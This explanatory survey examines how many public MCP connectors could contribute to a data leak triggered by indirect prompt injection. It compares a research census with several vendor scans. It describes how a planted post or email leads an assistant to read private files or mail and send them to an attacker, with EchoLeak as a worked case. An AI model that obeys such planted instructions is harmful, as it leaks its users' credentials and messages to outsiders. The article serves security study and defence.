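# How many published MCP servers can take part in a data leak triggered by untrusted input

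## How a connected assistant can leak data, and what a survey of servers can count

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside software. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced it in late 2024. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers previously had to write a separate connection, with its own authentication and error handling, for every service their application used. With MCP, a developer writes one connector for a calendar or a database, and any application that supports the protocol can use it. By spring 2025, companies and volunteers had published thousands of these connectors, for services including GitHub, Slack and the 3D design program Blender. In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software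 kits, which gives some idea of the scale but is not a count of connectors or users.

An assistant connected in this way may read text written by a stranger while it has access to its user's files and mailbox, and that text can contain instructions. In 2025 and 2026, research groups and security companies tried to count how many published connectors could play a part in a data leak triggered by such text. Their figures range from a fraction of one percent to nearly all. Much of the spread comes from what each group chose to count.

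### Hosts, servers and tools

In MCP, the connector is called a server. It is a program that offers tools to an AI assistant through the protocol, and it may run on the user's computer or on a remote machine. A tool is a function, such as reading a file or sending an email. Each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which is a formal list of the parameters the function accepts. The host is the AI application the person uses, such as the chat program Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. It contains the language model. For each server, the host runs a client, a small module that carries messages between the host and that server.

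People find servers through public directories called registries. Companies and enthusiasts built the early ones, and the Model Context Protocol (2025) project launched an official registry in September 2025. A registry stores metadata about each server: its name, where to get it and how to install it. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* describes the official directory as a metadata repository for publicly accessible servers. Organisations can also run private directories, and Anthropic's *MCP Subregistry Server* mentions internal servers that their owners never publish, so a survey of public registries misses them.

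*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) breaks the handling of a request into seven steps. The host connects to its servers and collects the descriptions of their tools. The user types a request, which the host formats and passes to the model. The model, which also has the tool descriptions, either answers directly or names a tool and fills in its parameters. The client sends that call to the right server, the server runs the function and returns a result, and the client forwards the result to the model. The model may then call another tool or write an answer for the host to display, so several tools can run before the user sees anything.

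For leaks, the important step is the result's return to the model's context, the running text from which the model produces its next output. That text also contains the user's request. Under the design principles of the Model Context Protocol project, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. But the full history stays with the host, where the output of every server comes together.

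A person can stop a leak by denying a tool call. The current specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes tools as "model-controlled" and advises that a human should always be able to deny a tool call. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation, and the protocol does not mandate any particular way of involving the user.

### From a planted post to a leaked file

Indirect prompt injection is an attack in which instructions hidden in content the assistant reads take effect as if the user had given them. Without access to the assistant itself, an attacker can put these instructions somewhere it is likely to look, such as a web page, a forum, a calendar invitation or an email. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that this works because everything the model receives ends up in one sequence of tokens (the fragments of text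 that a model processes), and models cannot reliably weigh an instruction by where it came from. They do not obey every time, since the same input can produce different behaviour on different runs. Filtering is also hard, because software can check structured input against a fixed format, but instructions in ordinary language have no format to check (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*).

An attacker can use a planted instruction to steal data only if the assistant has three capabilities. An ingestion capability is the ability to add text to the model's context that an attacker could have written, as web search and social media readers do. A private-data capability is the ability to read files, messages, records or credentials that belong to the user or the organisation. An outbound capability is the ability to send or publish chosen text where an attacker can receive it, as an email tool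 does. An assistant with all three, whether from one server or several, has the leak combination, commonly called the "lethal trifecta", a name Willison gave it in June 2025.

These definitions have unclear boundaries, so a survey has to decide where to set them. A tool that reads a mailbox gives access to private data, and it is also an ingestion tool, because anyone can write to the mailbox. A tool that runs arbitrary commands on a computer can serve all three functions. Outbound capability is the hardest to define. Willison includes anything that makes a web request, even loading an image or showing a link for the user to click, since a web address can contain stolen text. Zhao and colleagues have a stricter requirement, that the tool be able to send or publish arbitrary text to an external destination. A plain web page reader is therefore an outbound tool by Willison's definition but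 probably not by theirs.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the whole sequence with a user who has connected three ordinary servers, one each for a social media site, local files and email.

1. The user asks for the latest posts about a conference. The assistant calls the social media tool, which returns several posts, and one of them contains instructions addressed to AI assistants. This step uses the ingestion capability.
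2. The model treats those instructions as part of its task and calls the file tool to open a local configuration file that holds access keys for other services. This step uses the private-data capability.
3. The model calls the email tool and sends the contents of the file to the attacker's address. This step uses the outbound capability.

The user gets the posts he asked for. If his host runs tools without asking for approval, he may see nothing else.

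Every program here worked as its author intended. Zhao and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot compromise the host, the model or any server, and cannot eavesdrop on the traffic between them. The attacker needs only a place to publish text and an inbox. A search for malicious servers would not flag these three, so the surveys have to examine what non-malicious servers can do.

The best-known case of the pattern is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that did not involve MCP. Copilot is the assistant in Microsoft's office programs, and it can search an employee's mail, documents and chats. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, found that an outsider could make Copilot leak such material by sending the employee one email. The employee did not have to click on anything. If the employee later asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved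 the email while answering, the data left in a web request that the employee's own program made automatically when it displayed the answer. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May and disclosed it on 11 June 2025. The public vulnerability record, which GCVE (2025) reproduces, lists Microsoft's severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and no known exploitation. Willison (2025) classed the flaw as an example of the lethal trifecta on the day of the disclosure. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, argued that the attack rests on general design flaws that other AI agents share. Aim offers a product against such attacks, so it had a reason to think the problem widespread, but others can check the claim.

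Checking for it in MCP is different from checking one office suite, because Microsoft controlled all of Copilot and could close the hole for every customer at once. MCP users combine tools themselves, often from unrelated developers, and Willison complains that no vendor can protect them when they do. His own MCP example, however, was GitHub's official server, which had all three capabilities by itself. The Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers adopted his term in March 2026 and came to much the same view, that the risk is a property of the session, meaning everything connected at one time, rather than of any single server.

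### Units of count and levels of claim

MCP tool annotations are four optional yes-or-no hints about whether a tool changes anything, whether the change is destructive, whether repeating the call is safe, and whether the tool deals with the outside world. None of them marks access to private data or the ability to send text out. Many servers provide no hints at all. A dishonest author can also declare a tool read-only when it deletes files, so MCP's maintainers tell hosts to distrust hints from untrusted servers. Five proposals for new annotations or related features were open in March 2026. In the meantime, a survey has to infer capabilities from tool descriptions, from source code or by running the servers.

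A survey must also choose what to count. Registry listings are the easiest to collect but the weakest evidence of a working program. Two listings can lead to the same server, a listing can outlive its software, and adding up registries that copy from each other inflates the total. Code repositories allow a closer look, but a repository may hold several servers or only an abandoned project. Counting runnable servers, meaning those the surveyor has managed to install and start, guarantees that the tools exist but leaves out servers that need a paid account or a company login. Counting tools instead of servers gives a server with sixty tools sixty times the weight of a server with one. Counting live endpoints, which are remote servers that answer at an internet address, shows what people have deployed but leaves out servers that run on people's own computers.

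The installed set is all the servers that one person has connected to one host. Leaks happen at this level, but it is the hardest to observe because the information sits on users' own machines. Even a complete list of someone's servers could understate the exposure, because hosts also have their own tools. The Model Context Protocol maintainers note that a single planted instruction can cause a leak when an agent has unrestricted command access, whether that access came through MCP or was part of the host.

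Whatever unit it counts, a study can make claims of three different strengths: that a capability exists, such as a tool that reads private files; that one server or a set of servers has the combination of capabilities needed for a leak; or that a leak happens, meaning that a model followed planted text and the data reached the attacker. A careful reading of descriptions can support a claim about capabilities, but a claim about leaks requires a trial. The result of a trial also depends on things that no server's author controls, such as which model the host uses and whether a person approves each call. Zhao and colleagues cite published usage figures in which about 20% of new users and over 40% of experienced ones let the assistant run everything without asking.

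An invented example shows how far apart honest answers can be. Suppose a registry lists these ten servers, with 40 tools between them.

| Server | Tools | Tools with a relevant capability |
|---|---|---|
| Web page reader | 2 | 2 ingestion |
| News search | 3 | 1 ingestion |
| Local files | 5 | 2 private-data |
| Company database | 4 | 1 private-data |
| Email | 6 | 2 both ingestion and private-data, 1 outbound |
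| Team chat poster | 2 | 1 outbound |
| Calculator | 4 | none |
| Time zones | 3 | none |
| Image resizer | 5 | none |
| Chart maker | 6 | none |

Ten of the 40 tools (25%) have at least one capability, and six of the ten servers (60%) have at least one such tool. Zhao and colleagues found a similar gap in real data, with a capability in 8.7% of tools but 27.2% of servers. Only the email server has the leak combination by itself, so 10% of the servers are self-sufficient. None of the tools is self-sufficient.

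If each user installs three of the ten servers, there are 120 possible sets, and 40 of them (33%) contain the leak combination. Thirty-six of those include the email server. The other four combine the chat poster with one of the two ingestion servers and one of the two private-data servers. Willison's broader reading of "outbound" also counts the web page reader as able to send data out, which raises the total to 51 sets, or 42.5%. Real users do not choose at random. People who want help with office work probably install email, files and web access together, which would raise the true share, while someone who only wants charts and time zones is not exposed to this kind of leak.

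The results also depend on which accounts the surveyor has. If he has none for the email, chat and database servers, he can start only the remaining seven, which leaves out the servers connected to accounts that hold data. Three of the seven (43%) still have a capability, but on the narrower definition none can send anything out, so the leak combination no longer appears in his results, either in a single server or in any set of them.

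A trial would measure the share of runs that leak data. Suppose a tester connects the web page reader, the file server and the chat poster, plants an instruction on a page, and makes the same request ten times. If the file leaks in four of those runs, the leak rate is 40% for that one model, planted text and approval setting, and it can't be converted into a share of the ten servers.

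## Tool-by-tool census of what servers can do

Zhao and colleagues labelled every tool on 1,360 public MCP servers by capability, then tested the tools that looked useful for a leak. They found at least one of the three capabilities on 370 servers (27.2%) and all three on two (0.15%). The other 368 could contribute to a leak only in combination with other servers.

Both figures depend on how the team decided that a tool had a capability, and this method changed between versions of the paper. The first version, *Mind Your Server* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025), published on 8 September 2025, reported that almost 80% of servers had at least one capability. The revision of 25 November covered the same servers and tools but counted only tools that also passed a trial.

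### How MCP-SEC labels and tries tools

The team built a program called MCP-SEC for the census. Its crawler collects each server's name and source code link from three public lists: the directories PulseMCP and MCP Market, and Awesome MCP Servers, a list that volunteers keep on GitHub. It then removes duplicates and keeps only servers that a user can start with npx (for JavaScript) or uvx (for Python), commands that download a program with its dependencies and run it. This restriction let the team run more than a thousand third-party programs on one MacBook in a home network. PulseMCP supplied 784 of the servers, MCP Market 310 and Awesome MCP Servers 266.

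MCP-SEC then connects to each server, retrieves its list of tools, and stores every tool's name, description and input schema. It collected 12,230 tools, an average of nine per server.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, does the first round of labelling. The team had found that fixed rules could not handle the variety of descriptions and that smaller models made too many mistakes. GPT-4o receives all of a server's tools together. For each tool, it writes a short summary, its reasoning, and any of the three capabilities that apply. A tool that takes a web address and returns the page's text gets the ingestion label. A tool described as reading a file and uploading its contents gets both the private-data and outbound labels.

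Three human reviewers then checked the labels. Their agreement was 0.72, where 1 means they never differed, so a fair number of tools were open to dispute. The checking took 71 hours, or 21 seconds per tool on average. According to the November version, the reviewers worked mainly from GPT-4o's summary, reasoning and proposed label, and used the original description for reference. People who see a proposed answer first tend to lean towards it, so the reviewers' approval is weak evidence that the model's labels are right. Their approval also doesn't show whether the description is true, because the model and the reviewers relied on the same text by the tool's author.

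The trial runs deal with that second problem. For each label a tool has received, MCP-SEC generates one request that mentions the tool by name. A program that simulates keyboard and mouse input enters the requests into the code editor Cursor one after another and saves the chat logs. The test material contains planted text markers that are easy to recognise if they appear in the log. GPT-4o reads each log and a person checks its verdict, which took another 143 hours.

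What counts as a pass depends on the label:

- For ingestion, the target content has to appear in the conversation.
- For private data, the tool has to return something sensitive, such as a confidential file, the message history of another application, or the computer's environment variables (settings that often include access keys).
- For outbound, the assistant has to call the tool with private data in its parameters, and the tool has to send a message.

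In all of these trials, the researchers asked for the tool directly rather than tricking the model into using it. A pass therefore shows that the tool works as labelled, which supports a claim about capability, the weakest of the three kinds of claim. The researchers tested actual leaks separately, with planted instructions and a small number of server combinations.

### From 12,230 tools to two servers

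| Stage | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tools collected | 12,230 | 100% of tools |
| Tools flagged from their descriptions | 5,666 | 46.3% of tools |
| Tools confirmed in a trial | 1,062 | 8.7% of tools |
| Servers with at least one confirmed tool | 370 | 27.2% of servers |
| Servers with all three capabilities | 2 | 0.15% of servers |

Of the flagged tools, 18.7% passed the trials. If those passes are sound, the precision of the description stage is at least 18.7%, since a correctly labelled tool can still fail when the tester has no account for it. Precision as low as 18.7% would be poor for a method that other surveys use without any trials. The results don't give recall, because MCP-SEC ran trials only on flagged tools and so could not detect capabilities that GPT-4o and the reviewers missed among the other 6,564.

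Of the 1,062 confirmed tools, 487 can bring in outside text, 406 can read private data and 190 can send data out. All but 19 have only one of these capabilities. Of those 19, nine can bring in outside text and read private data, four can read private data and send data out, four can bring in outside text and send data out, and two can do all three.

Zhao and colleagues' example of a tool with all three capabilities is execute-command, which runs any command the model writes. It can download a page with planted instructions, open a file of access keys and upload that file to the attacker's site.

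The census found 128 servers with an ingestion tool, 155 with a private-data tool and 96 with an outbound tool. Ingestion is the most common capability among tools, but private-data access is the most common among servers, because a few servers have many ingestion tools. Bright Data, a web-scraping service, and Gitee, a Chinese code-hosting site, have 18 each, and Chinese Trends Hub, which collects trending topics, has 17. Seven servers account for a fifth of the ingestion tools in the census. Avoiding those seven would still leave 121 servers that could bring in planted text.

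The three server counts sum to 379, nine more than the 370 servers with at least one capability, because some servers are counted more than once. Two servers have all three capabilities, which accounts for four of the extra nine, so five must have exactly two and the other 363 only one.

In this census, 2 of the 1,360 servers can carry out the whole leak sequence alone. The 27.2% figure (370 servers) also includes servers that can carry out only part of it, such as one that fetches news headlines or one that reads local files.

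With so small a count, chance matters. A standard way to express this is the Wilson interval, a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with an observed proportion. With p as the observed proportion, n as the sample size and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

The range for 2 out of 1,360 servers is about 0.04% to 0.53%, and even the upper end is about one server in 190. The range for the 370 servers is 24.9% to 29.6%. These ranges are calculated as if the sample were a random draw from all public servers and every label were correct. Neither is true, and labelling errors are probably much larger than the effect of chance.

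Willison's broader definition of outbound could also change the count. If every confirmed ingestion tool also counted as outbound, because it contacts an outside address, a server would need only ingestion and private data to have the leak combination. Only seven servers have more than one capability, so at most seven (0.5%) could qualify.

### What the trials removed

The September version reported that "nearly half" of all tools had a capability. That matches the 46% that the revised paper gives for flagged tools, so the first version most likely published the output of the description stage as its result. Adding up the server categories in each version's table gives totals that can be compared. Both tables leave out the 140 servers that the team filed under "others", so the revised totals here are slightly below 128, 155 and 96.

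| | September 2025 | Revised | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools with at least one capability | nearly half | 8.7% | about a fifth |
| Servers with at least one capability | almost 80% | 27.2% | about a third |
| Servers with an ingestion tool | 542 | 116 | 21% |
| Servers with a private-data tool | 477 | 144 | 30% |
| Servers with an outbound tool | 330 | 86 | 26% |

The revised paper replaced the earlier figure of "80% of MCP servers", but its conclusion changed much less than its numbers. Both versions describe the attack as "not a theoretical edge case but a pervasive and practical risk". The program committee of the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a major academic conference, accepted the revised paper and listed no noteworthy concerns. The committee's review cites the 370 servers and 1,062 tools.

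The replacement figure of 27.2% may be a lower bound on the share of servers with a capability. About 30% of the servers needed a token, a key that the service behind the server issues to its customers, and many of these tokens were hard to obtain. Without its token, a mail or database tool returns an error message, so MCP-SEC has no evidence that the tool works and leaves it out of the confirmed count, as it would a harmless tool.

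About 408 of the 1,360 servers (30%) needed a token. If all of them had a capability and none passed a trial, the true total would be 778 servers, or 57%. That is an extreme case, since the team did obtain some tokens and some of the 408 must be harmless, and it is still well below 80%. Roughly 700 servers dropped out of the count between the two versions, at least 300 of them for a reason other than a missing token. Some descriptions presumably overstated what the tool could do, and some programs may have been broken. Other tools may have had nothing to find, because a tool that searches a company's records will not return anything sensitive on a researcher's laptop.

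The pattern of losses suggests that access played a part. Private-data tools were lost least often, and many of these read files on the user's own computer, which requires no account. Among the 54 communication and email servers, the number with an ingestion tool fell from 21 to three and the number with a private-data tool fell from 34 to nine, but this doesn't mean that most mail servers cannot read mail.

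### Is two too low?

Missing tokens matter more for the count of two than for the count of 370, because a server needs only one working tool to be among the 370 but must pass in all three roles to be among the two. Servers for email, team chat or project management typically read from and write to the same account, which makes them likely candidates to have all three capabilities. They are also the sort of server that needs a token.

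The overlaps are suspiciously rare. If the three capabilities were distributed independently across the 1,360 servers, about 31 servers would have exactly two and one would have all three. The census has five with exactly two. Overlaps were much more common in September, when the category counts added up to 1,349 capabilities on at most about 1,090 servers, or at least 1.2 per server. After the trials, the average was 1.02. Some of the rarity may be real, because many developers write a server for a single job. But removing servers at random would have left about as much overlap as before, so the trials either removed servers with more than one capability more often, or removed capabilities one at a time from servers that stayed in.

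The trials also tend to undercount capabilities because MCP-SEC writes only one request per label, so a tool with a single label can be confirmed only for that capability. For example, suppose GPT-4o labels a tool that runs arbitrary commands as private-data because its description mentions files. The tool passes a trial that involves reading something, but MCP-SEC never tests whether it can download a page or send anything.

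Something like this may have happened to DesktopCommanderMCP, a popular server that lets an assistant run terminal commands on the user's computer. Zhao and colleagues list it as having only private-data tools, although by their own argument about execute-command, a general command tool would also count as an ingestion and outbound tool. Of the 71 servers they place in the command-execution category, 18 have a confirmed private-data tool but only four have an outbound one. If all 18 can run unrestricted commands, which the paper does not establish, the number of self-sufficient servers would rise from two to between 18 and 20, or about 1.4%.

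Gitee's results raise a similar doubt. All 18 of its confirmed tools have only the ingestion label. GitHub offers the same kind of service, but its official server, which Willison used as an example, has the full combination needed for a leak. The difference could come from the tools each company chose to offer, the contents of the test account, or the labelling.

These corrections would all raise the count, but none that the published numbers support would bring it close to 27%, and even 20 servers would be a small minority.

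### The Microsoft 365 server and other loose ends

One of the study's attack trials used a server for Microsoft 365 that has all three capabilities, so it ought to be one of the two servers counted as having them. Whether it can be depends on which servers offer the two tools that each have all three capabilities, because any server that offers such a tool has all three as well.

If those two tools belong to different servers, those servers are the two counted, and the Microsoft 365 server is one of them only if it offers one of the tools. That seems unlikely for an office suite, given that the paper's example is a command runner. If both tools belong to the same server, the Microsoft 365 server could be the second. If it is not one of the two, the census recorded fewer capabilities for it than the team used in its own attack, and the true count is at least three.

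Such a mismatch can easily occur with tools that read email. *The Demo Site of Parasites in the Toolchain*, a website that accompanies the paper and hides the servers' names, describes a chain made entirely of email functions. The assistant reads past emails, one of which contains planted instructions, then collects all of the user's past emails and sends them to the attacker. A reviewer with 21 seconds per tool might well label the mailbox reader as ingestion or as private-data but not both, so the server would appear to lack a capability it has.

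The September version named two servers with all three capabilities: Canvas LMS, which connects to a system for running university courses, and Discogs, which connects to a music database. The revised table gives Discogs 15 ingestion tools and one outbound tool, but no private-data tool passed, so Discogs cannot be one of the two servers in the revised count. That result is plausible for a music database, but it could also reflect an empty test account.

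A few of the revised figures are inconsistent. The paper's breakdown of servers by combination of capabilities adds up to 368, but the total is 370. If 368 is right and the three separate counts are correct too, seven servers, not five, would have exactly two capabilities, and the limit under Willison's broader definition of outbound would rise from seven servers to nine. The share of servers with at least one capability would be 27.1% instead of 27.2%.

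The error about the Hacker News server is more telling because it concerns what the tools do. Hacker News is a discussion site where anyone can post. The table of high-risk servers lists nine of the server's 11 tools as outbound, but the paper's text treats them as ingestion tools. Fetching posts is ingestion under the study's definitions. If the wrong label also went into the totals, the correct numbers are 496 ingestion tools and 181 outbound tools, and each server count changes by one.

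The same table has other errors. It lists 18 private-data tools for DesktopCommanderMCP, which is the server's total number of tools, but the percentage beside it corresponds to ten. For a server called MCP Connect, it lists 13 of 26 tools as risky but gives the share as 59.1% instead of 50%. These look like copying mistakes and hardly affect the headline results. But the table covers only ten servers, which the authors singled out, so a similar rate of error in the other 360 would not be surprising.

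The confirmed count is not a strict lower bound either, because some servers pass only under a broad definition of private data. Agentic Tools, a server that stores task lists and notes for AI agents, has 15 private-data tools in the census, but a task list may contain business secrets or nothing of interest. Counting only mail, personal files and credentials would give fewer than 155 private-data servers.

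### Which servers the census leaves out

The requirement that a server start with npx or uvx excludes servers that come as Docker images (packages that contain a small operating system along with the program), servers that users have to build from source code, and remote servers that companies run on their own machines and users reach through a web address. The crawler works from links to GitHub, so it also misses closed-source products.

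These exclusions probably affect some capabilities more than others. The census includes many small programs that run on the user's computer, where they can easily read local files. Companies that hold their customers' mail, documents or sales records have good reason to run the server themselves, and such a server could easily combine reading, searching and sending. If the missing servers often do, the sample understates how often one server has the leak combination, but the census has no data on them to show by how much.

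The sample also counts every server equally, regardless of how many people use it. The 27.2% is therefore a share of published servers, not the chance that a server on someone's computer has a capability.

The collection dates from the summer of 2025, just before the official MCP registry opened in September. The revised version covers the same 1,360 servers and 12,230 tools as the first, so the new trials refined the labels but added no newer servers or tools.

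## Scans published by security companies and tool makers

Zhao and colleagues found the leak combination on two of 1,360 servers. Security companies and developers of scanning tools have published much higher figures for combinations they consider dangerous: 9% of servers in one scan, 6.2% in another and about 46% in a third. None of these percentages is the share of servers with all three capabilities.

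### Two capabilities instead of three

Golan Yosef, co-founder of Pynt, which sells API security software, analysed 281 popular MCP setups from public documentation and open-source agent frameworks in *Quantifying Risk Exposure Across 281 MCPs* (2025). He checked each one for a "sensitive capability" and for input from an untrusted source. Of the setups, 72% had a sensitive capability, 13% took untrusted input and 9% met both conditions, which Pynt calls "high risk".

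If the two traits were unrelated, 0.72 × 0.13 = 9.4% of the 281 setups would have both, which is 26 or 27 setups. The rounded figure of 9% corresponds to 24 to 26. Setups that take untrusted input therefore have a sensitive capability about as often as setups overall (roughly 69% against 72%), though only 36 or 37 setups take untrusted input, too few to rule out a moderate link in either direction. The 9% adds little to the two separate shares. Because almost three quarters of the setups have a sensitive capability, it mostly reflects how many take untrusted input.

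Pynt's sensitive capabilities include writing to disk, running code and calling APIs with high permissions. VentureBeat, a technology news site, also lists access to the file system, and gives web pages, Slack messages, email and RSS news feeds as the untrusted inputs. Accepting untrusted input is close to an ingestion capability, and Pynt's 13% for it is not far from the 9.4% of servers in Zhao and colleagues' census. Pynt's category of sensitive capabilities is much broader than private-data access or a way to send data out. At most 18% of the servers in the census had either of those, compared with Pynt's 72% for sensitive capabilities.

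A news-feed reader that can also restart cloud machines would therefore be high-risk. An attacker could do damage through it, but it has no private files to leak. A mail server that reads and sends messages would also be high-risk, and it does have the leak combination. Pynt's 9% figure covers both kinds without separating them. Nearly every server with the leak combination should fall within the 9%, because Pynt counts access to private files or accounts as a sensitive capability. If the labels are right, 9% is roughly the upper limit for the leak combination in this sample.

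Pynt describes these setups as "fully exploitable with no human approval", but it based that label on the two traits and attacked only a few of the setups. In one trial, a crafted email led an assistant to run the attacker's code, but that setup paired an email server with a separate code interpreter, so the trial is weak evidence of what one server can do alone. Hosts can also require human approval, and turning it on is Pynt's first recommendation. VentureBeat nevertheless reported that a single plugin has "a 9% exploit probability". A real probability would also depend on how often attackers try and how often the model follows their instructions. Pynt's estimates for several servers together, which reach 92% for ten, are based on the same two traits.

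It isn't clear what each of the 281 items is. Pynt calls them setups, configurations and plugins, and "AI agents" in the title of a webinar, *MCPs Exposed*. If some contain several servers, the 9% is not purely a figure for single servers.

The open-source scanner munio looks for a different pair of capabilities. Its developers ran it on 763 public servers in March 2026 and found "toxic data flows" on about 350 of them (46%). The scanner starts a server with npx, collects its list of tools and assigns each tool to categories such as reading files or sending messages. It then applies rules about which pairs are dangerous. munio's *Scan Layers* gives the example of a server with one tool that reads files and another that sends email, which together could leak a file's contents.

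The scan found 7,425 such flows, about 21 per affected server. Each flow pairs a reading tool with a sending tool, so a single server with five reading tools and four sending tools has 20 flows. The number of affected servers is therefore the better measure.

A server can have a toxic flow without taking in any outside text. Invariant Labs (2025), the research division of the security company Snyk, introduced toxic flow analysis in July 2025 as a defence against indirect prompt injection. Snyk's *Securing the MCP Servers Ecosystem* ties this analysis to all three parts of the lethal trifecta, whereas munio's example involves only reading private data and sending it out. Some of munio's rules don't concern leaks, such as the one for servers where one tool can weaken the assistant's safety settings and another can run code.

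The looser definition raises the munio scan's count, but it can't explain the whole gap with the census, in which at most seven servers (0.5%) had both a private-data tool and an outbound tool. Testing explains part of the rest. The munio scan relied on servers' declarations about their tools, and in the census only 18.7% of the tools flagged that way passed a trial. But even before the trials, only 27% of the servers in Zhao and colleagues' September table had an outbound tool, so at most 27% could have had both kinds. The munio scan's categories are probably broader too.

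The sample leans towards servers that need no login, because munio's developers supplied no credentials and servers that demanded a token did not connect. Estimates of the share this excludes differ widely. Astrix (2025), a security company, found that about 88% of servers require credentials, while Zhao and colleagues found that about 30% needed a token. Either way, the sample probably has too few servers for mail, team chat and customer records, and too many that work on local files. Adding the missing servers could raise or lower the 46% figure.

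### A code audit that looked for the trifecta

The makers of Veritensor, another open-source scanner, looked for the lethal trifecta by name. For *Security Audit Finds RCE Risks in 6.2% of MCP Servers* (2026), they copied 2,023 servers from a directory on GitHub and searched the files without running them. They found at least one problem in 125 repositories (6.2%) and describe the problems as direct routes to running code on the host machine, changing databases without authorisation or sending data out.

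The article doesn't give a separate figure for the trifecta, but its other numbers limit what that figure could be. It breaks down the audit's 500 findings as follows.

| Category | Findings |
|---|---|
| Running operating system commands | 174 |
| Reading secrets from environment variables | 92 |
| Changing databases | 80 |
| Writing files without restriction | 71 |
| Possible data exfiltration | 41 |
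| Not itemised | 42 |

The article rates trifecta findings as critical, but the 41 possible exfiltration findings match its medium rating. The trifecta findings are therefore most likely among the 42 findings it does not itemise, along with others such as passwords written into the code. Even if all 42 were trifecta findings from different repositories, they would cover only 2.1% of the servers.

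The audit could also have missed many cases. According to Veritensor's documentation, the scanner looks for the trifecta in configuration files, where a user lists the servers a host should connect to. A server's repository doesn't have to contain such a file. The documentation's example defines the trifecta as "filesystem + network + private data", without making untrusted text a separate condition. A low count from this check would therefore be weak evidence that the leak combination is rare.

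The 6.2% figure has a similar weakness. Veritensor's code check reads only Python files, but developers also write MCP servers in JavaScript and TypeScript. The article does not break the sample down by language. If the sample includes servers in those languages, Veritensor counts them as clean unless it finds a problem in a configuration file, and the true share with the problems Veritensor looks for is higher.

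Other features of the audit raise the figure. Veritensor flags a tool that runs commands or changes a database if the code contains no confirmation step, but MCP leaves that step mainly to the host. Veritensor's makers give the example of a server for managing Kubernetes, a system that runs applications across many machines, and concede that such a server is useful and not inherently wrong. Astrix found that 79% of API keys reach servers through environment variables, so reading one is also ordinary behaviour. Veritensor's makers admit that tools don't always return these values, but argue that an attacker could get them through error logs.

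### Why the three scans differ

| | Pynt | Veritensor audit | munio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | July 2025 | 2026 | March 2026 |
| Sample | 281 popular setups | 2,023 copied repositories | 763 servers that connect without a login |
| Basis of the label | Two traits judged for each setup | Code and configuration files | Tools as the server declares them |
| What counts | Untrusted input plus a sensitive capability | A risky operation without a safeguard | A risky pair of tools, such as a file reader and an email sender |
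| Requires untrusted input | Yes | No | No |
| Requires a way to send data out | No | No | Only in rules about leaks |
| Share flagged | 9% | 6.2% | About 46% |

The percentages differ mostly because each scan counts something different. A Python server that lets an assistant delete database tables without confirmation would count toward Veritensor's 6.2% but not Pynt's 9%, because it takes in no untrusted text. A server that reads local files and can send email but not receive it would count toward munio's 46%, but it isn't high-risk by Pynt's definition for the same reason. Neither server alone has all the capabilities needed for a leak triggered by untrusted input, but a user who connected the second one along with a web page reader would have them all.

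These results are consistent with the census. If only 0.15% of servers had all three capabilities, Pynt could still find 9% with its two traits, and munio could still find risky pairs on 46%. The scans also make it less likely that a large share of servers can carry out the whole sequence alone, since even Pynt's broader definition covers only 9% of them.

The publishers all had something to promote, and outsiders can only partly check their work. In the press release announcing its figures, Pynt recommends its own product for controlling MCP risks. It says the dataset and detailed method are in the full report, which readers have to unlock on its website.

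Veritensor's makers published their findings on GitHub without server names, so readers can recount the findings in each category but can't look up the code behind a particular one. The scanner is free, and its documentation mentions an enterprise server and enterprise features.

munio is free, open-source software too, and its developers use the scan to promote both the scanner and a companion program that blocks dangerous tool calls. They withhold the names of servers with unpatched vulnerabilities. Anyone can run munio or Veritensor on the same public directories, but the servers have probably changed since, so a different result would not show that the original was wrong.

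### Larger scans that count something else

Several scans with larger samples measure other kinds of risk. In *Threat Research*, Naamnih and Ginzburg (2025) of the security company Backslash examined the code of thousands of public servers that run on users' own computers. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the sample was 7,000 servers, and around 70 of them, or 1%, had severe flaws.

The most common problem, found on hundreds of servers, was that they accepted connections from any machine on the same local network. A stranger on a café's wireless network could then call their tools. Dozens of servers allowed arbitrary commands, and several had both problems, which Naamnih and Ginzburg call a "toxic combination". Unlike in munio's toxic flows, the attacker connects to the server directly and does not need to plant text for an assistant to read.

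Naamnih and Ginzburg also describe one case much closer to the leak pattern. A harmless-looking public document could set off a chain of compromise in a popular tool with tens of thousands of users, because the server passed the document's contents to the assistant. The server's code was not at fault. They withheld the details while they worked with the vendor, so outsiders could not judge the case from their post.

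Alongside the research, Backslash launched a searchable database and a free assessment tool for security teams, which requires registration. Readers can look up servers from unverified publishers in the database, but Backslash was still privately disclosing its findings about servers from verified ones. The post gives only rough totals, "hundreds" and "dozens". SC Media then presented the sample size as a finding, reporting that more than 7,000 servers were exposed to the internet.

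Backslash found no obviously malicious servers. In the same month, VirusTotal's *What 17,845 GitHub Repos Taught Us About Malicious MCP Servers* (2025) reported that nearly 8% of repositories might be malicious. VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, based the figure on a preliminary audit with its own Code Insight tool. The flagged repositories are only candidates, and VirusTotal warns that well-meaning developers also publish code with critical vulnerabilities. The leak pattern can occur without a malicious server, so neither result shows how common it is.

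The largest scans use the broadest categories. Island, which sells a browser with security controls for companies, scanned 33,563 server builds with 475,865 tools. *Island flags security concerns in nearly half of MCP servers* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that 49% of the builds had at least one finding that was more than informational and that 36% matched a rule marked for security review. Island does not present the 36% as confirmed vulnerabilities. That caution is sensible, since Oliveira and Fiser, in *Hunt Them All*, found that only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities an AI identified in server code were exploitable. PointGuard AI summarizes its assessment of 36,527 servers as letter grades, which also do not isolate the leak combination.

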